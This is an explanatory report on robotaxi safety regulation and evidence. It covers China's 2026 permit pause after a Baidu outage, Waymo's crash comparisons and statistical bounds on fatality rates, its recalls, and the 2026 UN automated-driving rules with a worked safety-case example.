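At the end of April, Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing permits for cars with level 4 automation. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), which carries the report, describes a meeting where three government agencies told local officials to review their robotaxi programmes. Companies could not add cars, start pilot projects or enter new cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Baidu's Wuhan service had been suspended since 1 April, but existing services elsewhere continued.

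Regulators had already frozen approvals for several months in late 2024, after people in Wuhan protested that robotaxis were taking work from taxi drivers (林, in *百度蘿蔔快跑集體癱瘓 中國暫停發放自駕車新牌照*). The 2026 pause was a response to a safety failure and was fairly short. The industry-wide review ended in late June, and some cities were issuing permits again by 23 July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). One of the first permits went to another company, Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen.

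On 3 August, 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that passengers could again book Apollo Go cars in three Wuhan districts. The restart excluded the busy centre, and FintecDaily describes long waits in one of the districts. By late November the industry was expanding again. The carmaker Xpeng, for example, had begun carrying passengers with no one in the driver's seat, according to Global Times' *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development* (2026).

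China also approved a mandatory safety standard, GB 44721—2026, on 30 July. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and requires automated cars to drive at least as safely as a competent, attentive person. It also sets rules for when and how they carry out minimal risk manoeuvres. The June draft addressed the problem suspected in Wuhan. According to 凤凰网, it required a car to cope by itself when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. A Baidu company and 18 vehicle manufacturers helped to draft the standard (Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026)). Their knowledge is useful, but their involvement makes independent testing more important. The standard requires third-party tests, and the industry ministry plans another standard on sharing data about safety events, according to 内蒙古新闻网's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026).

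### Judging a fleet without knowing the cause

Authorities in other places where Baidu operates may not know exactly what happened, even if investigators in Wuhan do. One such place is Hong Kong, where Apollo Go cars ran without drivers on the airport island from 27 July.

Baidu's published safety figures do not help with this question. In November its founder, Robin Li, described its safety record as about ten times that of human drivers (Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026)). The company also reports one airbag deployment per 14.4 million kilometres of driverless travel, according to am730's *蘿蔔快跑於8月與港鐵及機管局測試 複雜路段仍穩定運行*, but a hundred cars can block an expressway for two hours without any airbags deploying.

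An authority can learn more by testing the fallback. On a closed road, it could cut a car's connection at 80 km/h, then send an order to stop, and see where the car ends up. It could repeat the test with 20 cars at once to see whether they get in each other's way. The authority can do this without knowing what went wrong in Wuhan. But the tests would not show whether Baidu has repaired the original fault, or whether that fault could make the fallback fail too.

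Waiting to see whether the stoppage happens again is a weak test. If such a fault occurred at random once a year on average, there would be a 72 per cent chance of four months without one. Before granting a permit, an authority could instead require Baidu to hand over the investigators' findings, in confidence if necessary. That would help the authority, but the other robotaxi companies that had to inspect their own systems in April would still not know what fault to look for.

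## Waymo's crash record: what miles driven can and cannot prove

Waymo publishes far more about its safety than Baidu does. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places. The comparison is good evidence that the cars crash less often than human drivers do on city streets in ordinary conditions. It is much weaker evidence about deaths, which are still too rare to measure, and about conditions the cars seldom encounter.

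### Two comparisons with human drivers

Waymo classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone in it, inside or outside its car, regardless of fault. The table shows its results up to June 2026. The crash counts are calculated from its published percentages. The 95 per cent intervals are calculated from those counts, with the human crash rate treated as exactly known.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
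|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |

The interval for serious crashes is wide because there were only three. If Waymo's true rate meant an average of nearly nine over this distance, which is still far below 58, three or fewer would occur about one time in 40.

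The reduction is largest where the car's own driving matters most. A car has less control over being hit from behind than over whether it runs a red light. Waymo's cars had 15 crashes with other vehicles at junctions that injured someone, compared with 404 expected. They had 88 such crashes in rear-end collisions, compared with 169 expected.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers for 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile of the kind people usually report to the police, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The first figure is based on 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06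 for people. If chance variation in the count of 64 is the only uncertainty, the reduction is between about 60 and 76 per cent.

The institute found that Waymo's crash rate was lower than that of human drivers by 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, but the sample was small. The full study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and that other drivers ran into them 40 per cent less often.

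The two analyses agree closely on injury crashes, although they used different methods and mostly different periods. Both rely on Waymo's own crash reports and voluntarily disclosed mileage, so they are not fully independent. IIHS could not calculate a rate for two other robotaxi companies, Cruise and Zoox, because neither published its mileage.

### Matching the streets and the reports

A fair comparison measures a robotaxi fleet's crash rate against that of people driving on similar roads. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If the fleet does 70 per cent of its driving downtown, people driving in the same mix of places would average 4.8. A fleet with a rate of 3 looks slightly worse than people when compared with the 2.8 average, but its rate is 38 per cent lower than 4.8.

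Waymo makes this adjustment. It takes police-reported crashes and traffic volumes from the counties where it operates, keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets, and weights each small area by its own mileage there. This may partly explain why its San Francisco result, 90 per cent fewer injury crashes, is so much better than the 35 per cent reduction IIHS found. IIHS also counted crashes that only damaged property, and its data end earlier.

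The matching is incomplete. Crashes are more common late at night, but the traffic data are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day. None of its five areas gets much snow. The comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. Freeways account for 22 per cent of the crashes that human drivers report to the police, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance.

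Companies and human drivers differ even more in which crashes they report than in which streets they use. Under a federal order, companies have had to report very minor incidents, including a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. People leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported. The IIHS researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and kept only the 22 per cent for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. Because people fail to report many crashes that meet this standard, the comparison probably favours human drivers.

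Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, so it divides the police-reported rate by 0.68. Without this correction, its estimated reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be 74 per cent instead of 82. The 32 per cent is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. It does not adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments. The true rates for these are probably higher than the ones it uses, which would make its advantage larger.

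Robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. This probably lowers the injury rate somewhat. It can't explain most of the reduction, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with airbag deployment fell by the same 82 per cent.

Waymo's count also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, just as the police data omit vehicles that nothing touched. If a Waymo stops abruptly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the company's rate excludes that crash. The rate also excludes the harm from a delayed ambulance, as in the San Francisco power cut.

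### The 3/*n* rule

Suppose a car has the same small probability $p$ of a fatal crash in every mile, and that the miles are independent. The probability of no fatal crash in $n$ miles is $(1-p)^n$. For 95 per cent confidence, an assessor rules out every value of $p$ that would give such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest remaining value satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

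Waymo's cars had no serious crashes in 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles. By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on their serious-crash rate there is 0.045 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. They had none in Atlanta either, but over only 8.6 million miles. The upper bound there is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22, so Waymo's published reduction of 100 per cent is not yet good evidence that its cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Atlanta. At the human rate, there would be about a 15 per cent chance of no serious crashes over that distance.

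In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so

$$n \approx \frac{2.996}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death would show with 95 per cent confidence that autonomous vehicles were no worse. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover this distance. They concluded that nobody could prove safety by test driving before release.

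By Waymo's count, its fleet had driven just over 220 million miles by the end of March 2026. It drove about 50 million more in the following three months and, at that pace, passed 275 million in early July, with paying passengers in many of the cars.

However, Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents, lists one involving an empty Waymo in San Francisco in January 2025. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was giving way to a pedestrian. Boing Boing (2025) reports that another driver then ran over the motorcyclist and fled. In August 2026, another vehicle in Dallas threw a pedestrian into the path of an empty Waymo, much as in the Cruise collision. According to Alvarez (2026), the Waymo slowed before it made contact, and the pedestrian died in hospital. Police said nobody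 was at fault.

Each fatal crash raises the distance required. The table uses the same 95 per cent standard.

| Fatal crashes in *n* miles | Upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 711 million |

If San Francisco and Tempe were the only two fatal crashes in the 271.3 million miles, the best estimate of the rate is 0.74 per 100 million miles and the upper bound is 2.3. By this measure, Waymo's cars could be safer than the human average or about twice as dangerous. The comparison is rough because the human figure counts deaths rather than crashes and covers every type of road in the country. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths.

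The San Francisco and Tempe cars were both empty, and other people's driving seems to explain the death in Tempe. An assessor might reasonably leave out such crashes and count only those the robotaxi caused, but would then also have to remove from the human figure any crashes that were someone else's fault. If those made up a third of the human total, the benchmark would fall to 0.73 per 100 million miles, and a company would need to drive 412 million miles without causing a fatal crash to show it had matched that rate.

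Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating it to within 20 per cent would require data on about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the death rate of human drivers. At 200 million miles a year, Waymo would need 44 years to drive that far.

### Adding what engineers knew beforehand

The 3/*n* rule uses only the miles driven, but engineers also have evidence from the car's design, simulations and test tracks. In Bayesian inference, an assessor assigns a probability to each possible crash rate in advance, then revises these probabilities as the miles accumulate. With very few crashes, the result depends heavily on the starting probabilities, and nobody can justify a complete set of them.

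Conservative Bayesian inference reduces what the assessor has to justify. In its simplest form, the assessor states only a prior confidence $\theta$ that the system never fails in the relevant way. All the remaining doubt, $1-\theta$, goes on a crash rate just above the limit $p$. A perfect system is certain to have a clean record, and the other has one with probability of about $(1-p)^n$. After $n$ clean miles, Bayes' rule gives

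$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\theta}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

The most pessimistic assumption is that, if the system exceeds the limit, its crash rate is only just above it. A clean record would nearly rule out a system ten times worse than the limit, which would probably have crashed already, but a system only slightly worse is much harder to tell from an acceptable one.

Take a limit of 1 death per 100 million miles, a prior confidence of 0.5 and 100 million clean miles. A system at the limit would have such a record with probability 0.37, so the confidence is

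$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.37} \approx 0.73.$$

The table gives other cases.

| Prior confidence | After 100 million clean miles | After 300 million | After 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.993 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.994 | 0.999 |

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) replaces the claim that the cars never fail with a more believable one, that they are a hundred times safer than human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90 per cent confident in this claim needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of RAND's 275 million, to be 95 per cent confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. With 10 per cent prior confidence, the assessor needs 476 million miles.

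The result therefore depends on where the prior confidence comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest getting it from simple, conventionally verified safety monitors, as in runtime assurance. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, add simulated driving, closed-track trials and experience with similar systems. They think a high probability of never failing is plausible for an autonomous factory crane but not for a car in public traffic. Dangerous situations on the road are too complex for a simple monitor, and the company must also get passengers to their destinations in reasonable time.

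Prior confidence can also be badly misplaced. Bishop and colleagues recall that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy it. Both had gone through expensive checks. A later paper, *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024), cites the Boeing 737 MAX as another mistaken assessment.

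In the simplest form of the method, all the prior confidence is in a system that never fails, so one failure reduces that confidence to zero. The version used by Zhao and colleagues can still be used after a failure, but it then requires many more miles. After one death, an assessor with 90 per cent prior confidence would need 3.9 billion miles to show a rate below 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles. A common alternative, which starts by treating all rates as equally likely, requires 1.15 billion.

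Bishop and colleagues also consider the more modest question of how long a fleet can keep operating before a first mishap becomes too likely. With a prior confidence of 0.5, a mishap-free record of 100 million miles supports 95 per cent confidence in only the next 20 million. With a prior confidence of 0.82, the same record supports 95 per cent confidence in the next 100 million. In that second case, a fleet of constant size could run for another year after a mishap-free year before its record needed reassessing. A fleet that had started from nothing and kept growing steadily would cover the same number of additional miles in only five months.

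### When the next mile is different

All of these calculations assume that future miles resemble past ones. A similar assumption failed for Ingenuity, whose 71 earlier flights were poor evidence about landing on featureless sand.

Waymo's total combines the miles of many software versions, so it does not directly measure the software now on the road. The company explains, correctly, that dividing the miles by version would leave too few in each group for useful statistics. If Waymo changed its driving software every month, for example, each version would cover about 17 million miles at the company's recent pace. Even if nobody died, the upper bound on that version's death rate would be 18 per 100 million miles, sixteen times the human rate.

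Evidence from older versions still counts if the company can show that each change did not make the car less safe. Bishop and colleagues warn that this is difficult for learned software, where fixing one fault may introduce another, so that the failure rate fluctuates without lasting improvement.

A change of place or season raises the same problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) extends conservative Bayesian inference to a car that has driven through a winter and now faces summer in the same city. It assumes 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In its example, 1,000 failure-free driving scenarios in winter counted for only about as much as 120 in summer. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios already recorded, the winter evidence raised confidence in the car from 0.84 to 0.90. Further winter driving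 would have added little, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

This was a favourable case, since summer has less rain and darkness. A company that moves from dry cities to snowy ones, or from streets to freeways, can't assume that the new conditions are no worse, so its old miles would be even weaker evidence of safety there.

Miles in the same conditions may not be independent either. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers the case of an assessor who doubts that successive miles give separate evidence. A thousand trips down one street test the car less than one trip down each of a thousand streets, even if the mileage is the same.

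Finally, the records may lack detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) considered a monitor that can fail by braking unnecessarily or by not braking when it should. If the log records only that a failure occurred, the assessor has to allow for not knowing which kind it was. Salako and Muhammad found that even cautious attempts to use such data could give dangerously optimistic results.

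### Three recalls in seven months

An average over all miles can hide a serious weakness in a rare condition. Suppose Waymo's cars drive through floodwater for one mile in every 100,000. In 271 million miles, the fleet would have driven about 2,700 miles in floods. If none of them ended in a serious crash, the upper bound from the 3/*n* rule would still be 1,100 serious crashes per million miles, more than 5,000 times the human average on ordinary streets.

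If the true rate of serious crashes in floods were 100 per million miles, almost 500 times that human average, flooding would be expected to cause only 0.27 serious crashes in the fleet's whole history. This would add 0.001 per million miles to the fleet's overall rate, too little to notice.

Waymo's recalls concern such conditions. In December 2025, it recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, whose passengers may be crossing the road. *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (Dent, 2026) also describes a recall of 3,791 vehicles over flooded roads, after an incident in San Antonio.

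The third recall followed incidents in which cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps and entered construction zones, in some cases at speed. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* lists six incidents in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area. The recall affected 3,871 vehicles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo recalls 3,871 Robotaxis after cars drove into active construction zones* (2026). It was this large because the cars share their software.

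These faults hardly affect the crash statistics. A car that illegally passes a school bus is counted only if it hits someone, and Waymo's comparison excludes freeways. The company could have kept its 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes without fixing any of the three faults.

Some events are counted in the record but barely change it. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school, causing injuries that IIHS describes as minor. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. The crash adds one to a total of 183 injury crashes, but the total doesn't show whether the car should have been driving more slowly there, which would be more useful for a regulator to know.

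### Whether the average is enough

Waymo's defenders argue that its cars should be judged by total harm. Compared with people driving the same distance, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes and 55 fewer serious ones. Jonathan Adkins, chief executive of the Governors Highway Safety Association, argued in its response to the institute's study, *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), that data from millions of miles should count for more than a viral video or an isolated incident. Waymo also cites RAND modelling in which releasing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones.

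The argument is strong on the present figures. At the current pace, Waymo's cars avoid about ten serious crashes every three months. To cancel that benefit, the faults behind the recalls would have to cause about ten additional serious crashes over the same period, and nothing in the record suggests that they cause nearly that many.

The benefit per mile overstates the benefit per journey. If 40 per cent of a robotaxi's miles were empty, it would drive 1.67 miles for every mile with a passenger, and the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82 per cent per mile to 70 per cent per journey. That is still a large reduction when the ride replaces a trip in a human-driven car, but a ride that replaces a bus journey may increase the risk because it puts another car on the road.

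One objection is that the human average is too easy to beat, since it includes drunk and distracted drivers. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls being safer than people "better than nothing" but still an unacceptable standard. Kalra and Paddock reported that alcohol was a factor in 41 per cent of fatal crashes. Excluding those crashes lowers the human rate to about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles, assuming drunk drivers account for few of the miles. The distance a fleet must drive without a death to show that it matches the human rate then rises from 275 million to 466 million miles.

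A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles compared Waymo's cars with a stricter benchmark, human drivers in recent car models, which have better safety equipment. Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims. The comparison accounts for vehicle age but does not separate sober drivers from drunk ones. Waymo uses a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver in simulations, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

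A second objection concerns who bears the risk. Fewer collisions at junctions benefit everyone on the road, but they do not make it acceptable for a car to pass a school bus while children are crossing. Waymo knows about that hazard and can repair it without giving up the other benefits. The lower average crash rate is a good reason to keep the cars in service during the repair, provided engineers can restrict driving where the fault makes it dangerous, but it does not justify leaving the fault unrepaired.

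Recalls are also evidence that monitoring works. Waymo found a pattern across its fleet, told the regulator and changed the software in every car. A bad habit shared by thousands of human drivers can't be corrected this way. But the process can be slow. TechSpot's timeline for the construction-zone recall runs from 11 April to the decision on 8 June, and the fleet drove about 30 million miles in that time. The remedy may also fall short. The construction-zone incidents that led to California's freeway ban, which Kelety reported, happened in November 2026, five months after the recall decision.

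Outsiders have few ways to check this monitoring. The federal order requires companies to report crashes but not mileage. A June 2025 amendment brought the order's damage threshold closer to what people report, but also removed each crash's postcode from the form until September. IIHS considers the present system inadequate for continuously monitoring a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues write that reading every crash description by hand will become impossible as fleets grow.

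Waymo argues in a safety case, before releasing new software, that its cars are safe enough. It then uses the crash record to check that argument, not as proof in itself. Separate crash rates for particular conditions would make the check stronger. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes a method that estimates a failure probability for each type of situation and updates it as evidence arrives.

Estimating a failure rate requires a count of the situations the cars encountered as well as the failures. Thirteen entries into construction zones would be a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 if Waymo's cars had approached 13,000 closed ramps, but 1 in 2 if they had approached 26. A regulator could ask for the number of closed ramps, stopped school buses and flooded roads that the cars encountered, including those they handled correctly.

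## The United Nations rules of 2026: safety cases and monitoring in service

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for vehicles that drive themselves. A manufacturer has to present a safety case, let outsiders audit how it manages risk, and report dangerous events once its vehicles are on the road. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the company that wants to sell the vehicle, and a regulator has to judge whether that evidence is sufficient. The rules do not set a maximum crash rate, which hardly any manufacturer could show its vehicles met before release.

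### Two treaties with the same requirements

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the same technical requirements in two instruments because its members have joined different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty. When an authority in one country approves a vehicle type under the Regulation, the other countries that apply the Regulation accept that approval.

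Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty and does not provide for shared approvals. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party should start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and must notify the forum in writing if it concludes it can't. Twelve parties voted for the regulation, including the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, and Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules.

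The United States and China have not joined the 1958 treaty, so Waymo and Baidu will face national rules at home rather than the UN text. In January, China told the forum that its own regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

The Regulation is not yet in force. Under a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, the parties have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the Regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that have objected or said they will not apply it yet. The treaty notice is a better source for the Regulation's start date than UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, which reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month.

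### What a manufacturer has to show

The Regulation requires that an automated driving system not create unreasonable risk to its occupants or other road users, according to *UN automated driving regulation*, a summary by the law firm Shoosmiths. The system must also be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper from the British Department for Transport, quotes this second requirement and adds that it is a higher standard than the average driver meets.

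Nobody has a crash rate for competent and careful drivers, so comparing an automated system with them requires judgement. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is developing an assessment for lane-keeping systems, has in mind a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. This helps assessors picture the driver, but they still have no figure to compare the system against.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that being safer than a human driver is not enough, partly because total risk can fall while some people face more of it. Suppose human drivers on certain roads kill ten vehicle occupants and two pedestrians a year, and automated cars would kill four of each. Total deaths would fall by a third, but pedestrian deaths would double. An authority that looked only at the total would approve the cars, but it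 would have grounds to refuse if it applied the test of unreasonable risk.

To show that a system passes these tests, the manufacturer needs an audited safety management system that covers the product's whole life. Auditors look at how the company finds hazards, who may stop a release, and how it handles reports from the road. An audit can establish that a procedure exists and that staff follow it, but a poor procedure may pass. For example, Cruise had a procedure for approving crash reports, but the reports that went through it left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

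The manufacturer must also show that its tests are credible, whether they are run in simulation, on a track or on public roads. The obvious way to check a simulator is to repeat some of its scenarios with a real car and compare the results. If the simulated car stops in 30 metres and the real one needs 36, a simulated near miss of less than 6 metres could be a collision in reality. The engineers then have to correct the model or add a margin to every result.

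The safety case brings this evidence together. After release, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report critical and significant occurrences (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). Each vehicle also carries a recorder for safety-relevant data, so an authority can compare the manufacturer's account with data recorded at the time.

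Crashes are too rare to give early warning, so the European Commission has been looking for measures that can. It tested several on recordings of human drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to working papers summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means it ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832.

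These results are useful for ordinary traffic, but most warnings would still be false because normal driving is so much more common than crashes. Neither measure works for every failure, either. A robotaxi stopped in an expressway lane, as some were in Wuhan, has nothing ahead of it and would score as safe on both.

### How the rules on cybersecurity and updates fit in

Two older UN rules apply alongside the new ones, and *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026) lists both as part of vehicle approval. Regulation No. 155, in force since 2021, requires a manufacturer to run a cybersecurity management system, assess threats to each vehicle type, and watch for attacks after release. Its list of threats includes forged satellite-navigation messages. Regulation No. 156 requires a manufacturer to protect software updates from tampering, track which version each vehicle runs, and work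 out whether an update affects anything an authority has approved.

One event can involve all three regulations. Suppose researchers publish a way to bypass the pulse fingerprinting that protects a car's lidar. Under No. 155, the manufacturer must assess the threat. Its engineers write a filter that blocks the attack, and No. 156 governs how they send it to the cars. If the filter also shortens the lidar's range from 120 metres to 100, it weakens the evidence that the car detects pedestrians in time, so the manufacturer must revise the safety case under No. 185. A company that keeps three separate files could satisfy the first two regulations and overlook the third. The safety management system should prevent this, and auditors could test it by following one past update through all three files.

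In September 2026 the forum's working party on automated vehicles adopted amendments to both older regulations, dealing with software identification and updates (GlobalAutoRegs). In October the Netherlands proposed a further management system for AI, covering training data, model development and changes. Authorities would audit the company's process and would not have to reapprove each updated model, which would save a great deal of work because companies update their models often. It would also make the audit more important, because even a sound process can let through an update that makes a learned system worse.

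### At the limits of the operating domain

When a vehicle reaches the edge of its operational design domain (ODD), a person on board may take over. If nobody does, the system must fall back to a "mitigated risk condition", the rules' term for a minimal risk condition. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* shows that the drafters replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with this term in part of the text. The new term is a weaker claim about safety, and is probably more accurate for a car that has stopped in a traffic lane.

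The details were still under discussion in October, when the British delegation asked how to define this condition, how to assess its risk, and what the vehicle must do and record afterwards. The last question matters because the Cruise taxi did its worst damage after it had stopped. A separate proposal from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group would require the system to end a handover and fall back by itself if the person is not suitably engaged when the available time runs out.

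Another British paper distinguishes four kinds of remote support: shutting a system down, managing a fleet, advising a vehicle and driving it. It suggests that the forum might later write requirements for a vehicle whose expected support does not arrive. This happened to many Waymo cars during the San Francisco power cut. The general duty to avoid unreasonable risk already covers such cases, but a manufacturer can more easily dispute what a general duty requires than what a specific one does.

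The British delegation also found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 lack provisions for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions don't correspond to any requirement. In November, the forum received a guidance document meant to help authorities apply the Regulation consistently. The forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), so the Regulation could be in force for about two months before the guidance is final.

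Definitions also affect what a manufacturer has to analyse. In May, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. Others noted that the draft already describes animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviour. The drafting group agreed to return to the question.

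### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case starts from a claim, such as "this shuttle is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life". Evidence such as a test report can rarely support so broad a claim directly, so the argument divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with boxes for the claims, the reasoning that divides them, the context they assume and, at the bottom, the evidence.

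The University of York's SACE guidance provides reusable patterns for such trees. Hawkins and colleagues divide the top claim into safety inside the defined operating context and safety outside it. For the first branch, engineers identify hazardous scenarios and write a "safe operating concept" that specifies how the system must handle them. They then turn this concept into requirements for the whole system, its subsystems and their parts. At each level, they either show with evidence that a requirement is met or pass it down to the next.

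The second branch covers both planned operation by a person and unplanned departures from the context. Because it is a separate branch, a manufacturer cannot limit its safety argument to the conditions it designed for.

Black squares in the tree mark points that need their own argument, such as the list of hazardous scenarios. A company may prove that it has dealt with all 40 scenarios on its list, but the square prompts readers to ask why there are no others. The company might describe how it searched, who took part, and how many new scenarios it found in the last month of searching. That answer can justify confidence in the list but cannot prove that it is complete.

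Requirements are hard to divide among parts when a single AI model handles everything from camera image to steering command. Japan raised such "end-to-end" systems at the October meeting because their decisions are hard to inspect and reproduce, and investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident. In a conventional design, one branch of the argument can cover pedestrian detection and another braking. An end-to-end model may have no separate part that detects pedestrians, so its developers must rely more on tests of the whole vehicle and on independent monitors.

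### A shuttle in heavy rain

Consider a driverless shuttle with permission to operate in rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour. Its engineers have found that its sensors work reliably up to 16. When the rain sensor reads 8, the shuttle slows to 20 km/h and makes for the nearest parking place, which is never more than 0.9 kilometres away. All the figures in this example are invented. The claim is:

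*If the rain becomes too heavy during a trip, the shuttle parks before its sensors become unreliable.*

Under SACE, engineers assess what happens outside the operating context, and show that the system detects the boundary of that context and that its strategy for getting to safety works. The table gives one piece of evidence from each layer of protection.

| Layer | Supporting claim | Evidence |
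|---|---|---|
| Context analysis | Rain here intensifies by at most 2 mm/h per minute | Ten years of readings from local weather stations |
| Monitoring | The sensor reads at most 1 mm/h too low, and the monitor responds within 30 seconds | 200 runs through artificial rain on a test track, all within these limits |
| Cybersecurity | An attacker cannot forge the reading or change the alarm setting | Hired testers tried both for two weeks and failed |

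The argument joins the first two rows by calculating the time available. If the sensor reads 1 mm/h too low, the true intensity is 9 when the alarm goes off. The shuttle then has

$$\frac{16-9}{2} = 3.5 \text{ minutes}$$

before its sensors become unreliable. It needs half a minute to respond and 2.7 minutes to drive 0.9 kilometres, or 3.2 minutes in all. The claim holds with 18 seconds to spare.

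Setting out the argument this way shows where it is weak. Rain that intensified 10 per cent faster than the worst case on record would use up the whole margin, and ten years of readings may not include the worst storm. The 200 clean runs show with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 1.5 per cent of runs would exceed the limits, by the same 3/*n* rule that applied to Waymo's mileage. The security testers did not succeed in two weeks, but better ones might. The other two rows depend on the security row, because a forged reading would keep the monitor silent.

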